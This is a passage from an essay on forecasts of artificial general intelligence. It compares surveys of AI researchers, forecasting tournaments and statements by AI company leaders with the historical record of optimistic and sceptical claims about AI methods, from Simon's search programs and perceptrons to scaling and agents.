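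This argument applies better to a single step of a language model than to a whole answer. A reasoning model takes its own earlier output as input, which creates the missing loop and lets it repeat a procedure as often as its context allows. The Go result still shows that a system can perform superbly for years with a gap nobody has noticed.

Some of the respondents' other evidence later became outdated. A few told Live Science that GPT-5 had never appeared because of the obstacles to scaling, but OpenAI released it that August.

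### What newer surveys add

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided asking for forecasts in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the summer of 2024 they invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

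The surveys that do ask for dates produce a wide range of answers:

| Who answered | Target | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, by a strict definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

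The medians in the first two rows are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile because machines that outperform people at every task can do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to ignore adoption and consider only what was feasible. They also report that rewording the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median for the first row had moved 13 years earlier in the single year since the previous survey. Forecasts this sensitive are a poor guide to whether a particular training method will work.

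The other two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers separately survey superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as they do. This standard is far higher than the one Genewein and colleagues use, which is based on the median person.

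The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. These figures don't distinguish experts who think current methods are enough from those who expect two or three inventions along the way. The 24 years until 2050 are a long time in AI research, given that the transformer is only nine years old.

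Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that a smaller group of experts, the newest panel of Stanford's AI100 project, thinks scaling is reaching its limits. AI100 convenes a panel every five years to assess the state of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the newest panel also revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and examined why researchers had underestimated how far they could scale the transformer. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, had also served on AAAI's panel, so the two reports are not completely independent.

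### What the people building the systems believe

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect AGI soon, but they don't all think current methods are enough. Two people can predict the same date even if one thinks no breakthrough is needed and the other thinks one is needed and will come quickly.

In November 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in Cambridge that language models could improve a lot but that AGI would need another breakthrough. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, he wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Either he thought reasoning models were that breakthrough, or his idea of AGI had become less demanding.

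Anthropic's Dario Amodei comes closest to saying that no breakthrough is needed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. He based this on years of smooth improvement and on AI's growing role in building its successors.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more doubtful about the method. In December 2025 he said that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but that one or two more breakthroughs would probably be necessary. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. His colleague Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, before 2028, as Digg reported in November.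 In 2011, six years before the transformer, Legg was already forecasting human-level AI for about 2028. That forecast has held up well so far, but it can't have been based on confidence in today's methods.

All four have money and reputations at stake, since the promise of AGI attracts investors and staff. Russell told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Some prominent sceptics have commercial interests too, because Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun all run companies pursuing other approaches. Altman and Amodei see models months before the public does, which should make their forecasts for the next year or so better informed but gives them much less of an advantage in predicting what happens after that.

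### How the forecasts have done

So far, AI company leaders' short-range forecasts have been more accurate than their incentives would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, underestimating progress by a wide margin. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

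In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI was writing 80% of the code at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, in July 2026. Even there, the forecast was at least ten months late.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he included his own forecasts and found that they too had predicted slower progress than occurred. He had also predicted which methods would work, which is rarer than predicting dates. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent software all to keep producing gains through 2028, and after 18 months they still were.

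Forecasting tournaments are better evidence than a selection of past claims, because the organisers fix the questions in advance. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups of forecasters also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

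Forecasters seem to be underestimating progress again. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. The longest task length published for that reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and it doubled to about three hours before the survey closed. METR's November results imply roughly 7 to 13 hours, so models may already have reached the level forecast for 2030.

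These misses concern tests with clear scores, where AI has advanced fastest. The figures Naam collected suggest that forecasters might have been too optimistic if they had instead predicted how much of OpenAI's research the company's agents could do reliably.

### Claims about methods, from 1965 to 2025

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". His programs solved problems mainly by searching through possible sequences of steps. With 10 choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps but 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Genewein and colleagues raise the same difficulty today. They describe a large class of problems that people solve with good approximations but on which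 extra computation alone helps little.

By 1985 machines could do very little human work. Search, the method Simon and Allen Newell expected to work, did eventually achieve one of Simon's goals. In 1958 the two predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Progress on the broader goal of machines doing human work came from neural networks that learn from data, which Simon's programs didn't do.

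Sceptics made the opposite mistake by underestimating neural networks. In the 1950s, people hailed an early one, the perceptron, as a first step towards human-level intelligence, the kind of claim Dreyfus warned about. But by the 1980s, according to MIT Technology Review, the field had firmly decided that neural networks were a dead end, partly because of a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

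Their mathematics was correct. A simple perceptron with two inputs outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, and otherwise 0. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. That requires

*w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0

*b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the two in the second gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

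A network with one more layer solves the problem easily. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. In the 1980s researchers developed a practical way to train such networks, and after 2012 much larger ones became the dominant method for image recognition. The sceptics had correctly identified the perceptron's limits but misjudged where the idea could lead. Progress came from an addition to the method, followed by decades of faster computers and more data.

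**Expert systems.** The rule-based programs of the 1980s worked well in narrow fields, and many researchers thought that the main thing they lacked was more knowledge. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense as rules, which he estimated would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had more than 20 million rules and had taken over 1,000 person-years, without producing anything close to general intelligence. Adding rules kept extending what the system could do for decades, but it wasn't enough, and later progress in AI came from a different method.

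In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were only observed patterns that might not continue, that larger neural networks would remain untrustworthy, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

Taken literally, the title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was a very bad forecast. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score that the company placed in the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining, the method Marcus doubted. Later gains relied increasingly on reinforcement learning and tools, including symbolic ones such as proof checkers, which partly supports his proposal to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. He was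 also right that models would keep making confident mistakes.

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that larger pretrained models were bringing disappointing gains. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, responded publicly that "there is no wall".

The reports were largely accurate about the products. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and then used a smaller training budget for GPT-5. But scaling laws predict only small improvements in loss, so a disappointing model didn't mean the laws had failed. Meanwhile, adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced large gains, even as scaling up pretraining was giving less. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its most expensive setting, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o,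 although OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles.

**Agents in 2025.** Similar doubts arose a year later. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and expected making them work to take a decade. Many other people thought agents needed continual learning, world models or some other major addition. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

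As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposedly missing parts. More data, computation and reinforcement learning had made mistakes at each step less likely, until it was worth delegating a long job to an agent. This time the expected method was enough for the next advance. But agents still aren't reliable at everything, as their results on OpenAI's own tasks show.

### What this record can support

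These cases are famous because the claims were bold and most were wrong, so they can't show how often optimists or sceptics are right. Other cases would suggest a different conclusion. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based AI of his time. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up, was right about the method for decades but wrong about how soon it would replace people. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists five years later.

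Repeated false alarms are also weaker evidence than they feel. Suppose that AI had a 10% chance each year of running into a lasting obstacle. It would still get through five years without one 59% of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The failed predictions since 2022 that AI progress would stall are a reason to doubt the next such prediction, but they don't rule out a stall in 2030.

The cases show that a method's limits are a poor guide to the limits of its successors. Engineers overcame the limits of early neural networks by adding layers, and they kept language models improving by adding reinforcement learning. Decades of additions to rule-based AI didn't overcome its limits. It would have been hard to tell in 1985 which approach had more potential, and most experts wrongly chose rule-based AI.

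The most useful sceptics named a specific task that existing methods failed. Minsky and Papert identified a task that a perceptron could not learn, so researchers could check whether adding another layer solved it. Chollet did something similar with ARC-AGI-3, and within months developers found that better handling of context closed most of the gap. Engineers cannot test an expert's low probability for AGI unless the expert also names a task that current methods will fail.
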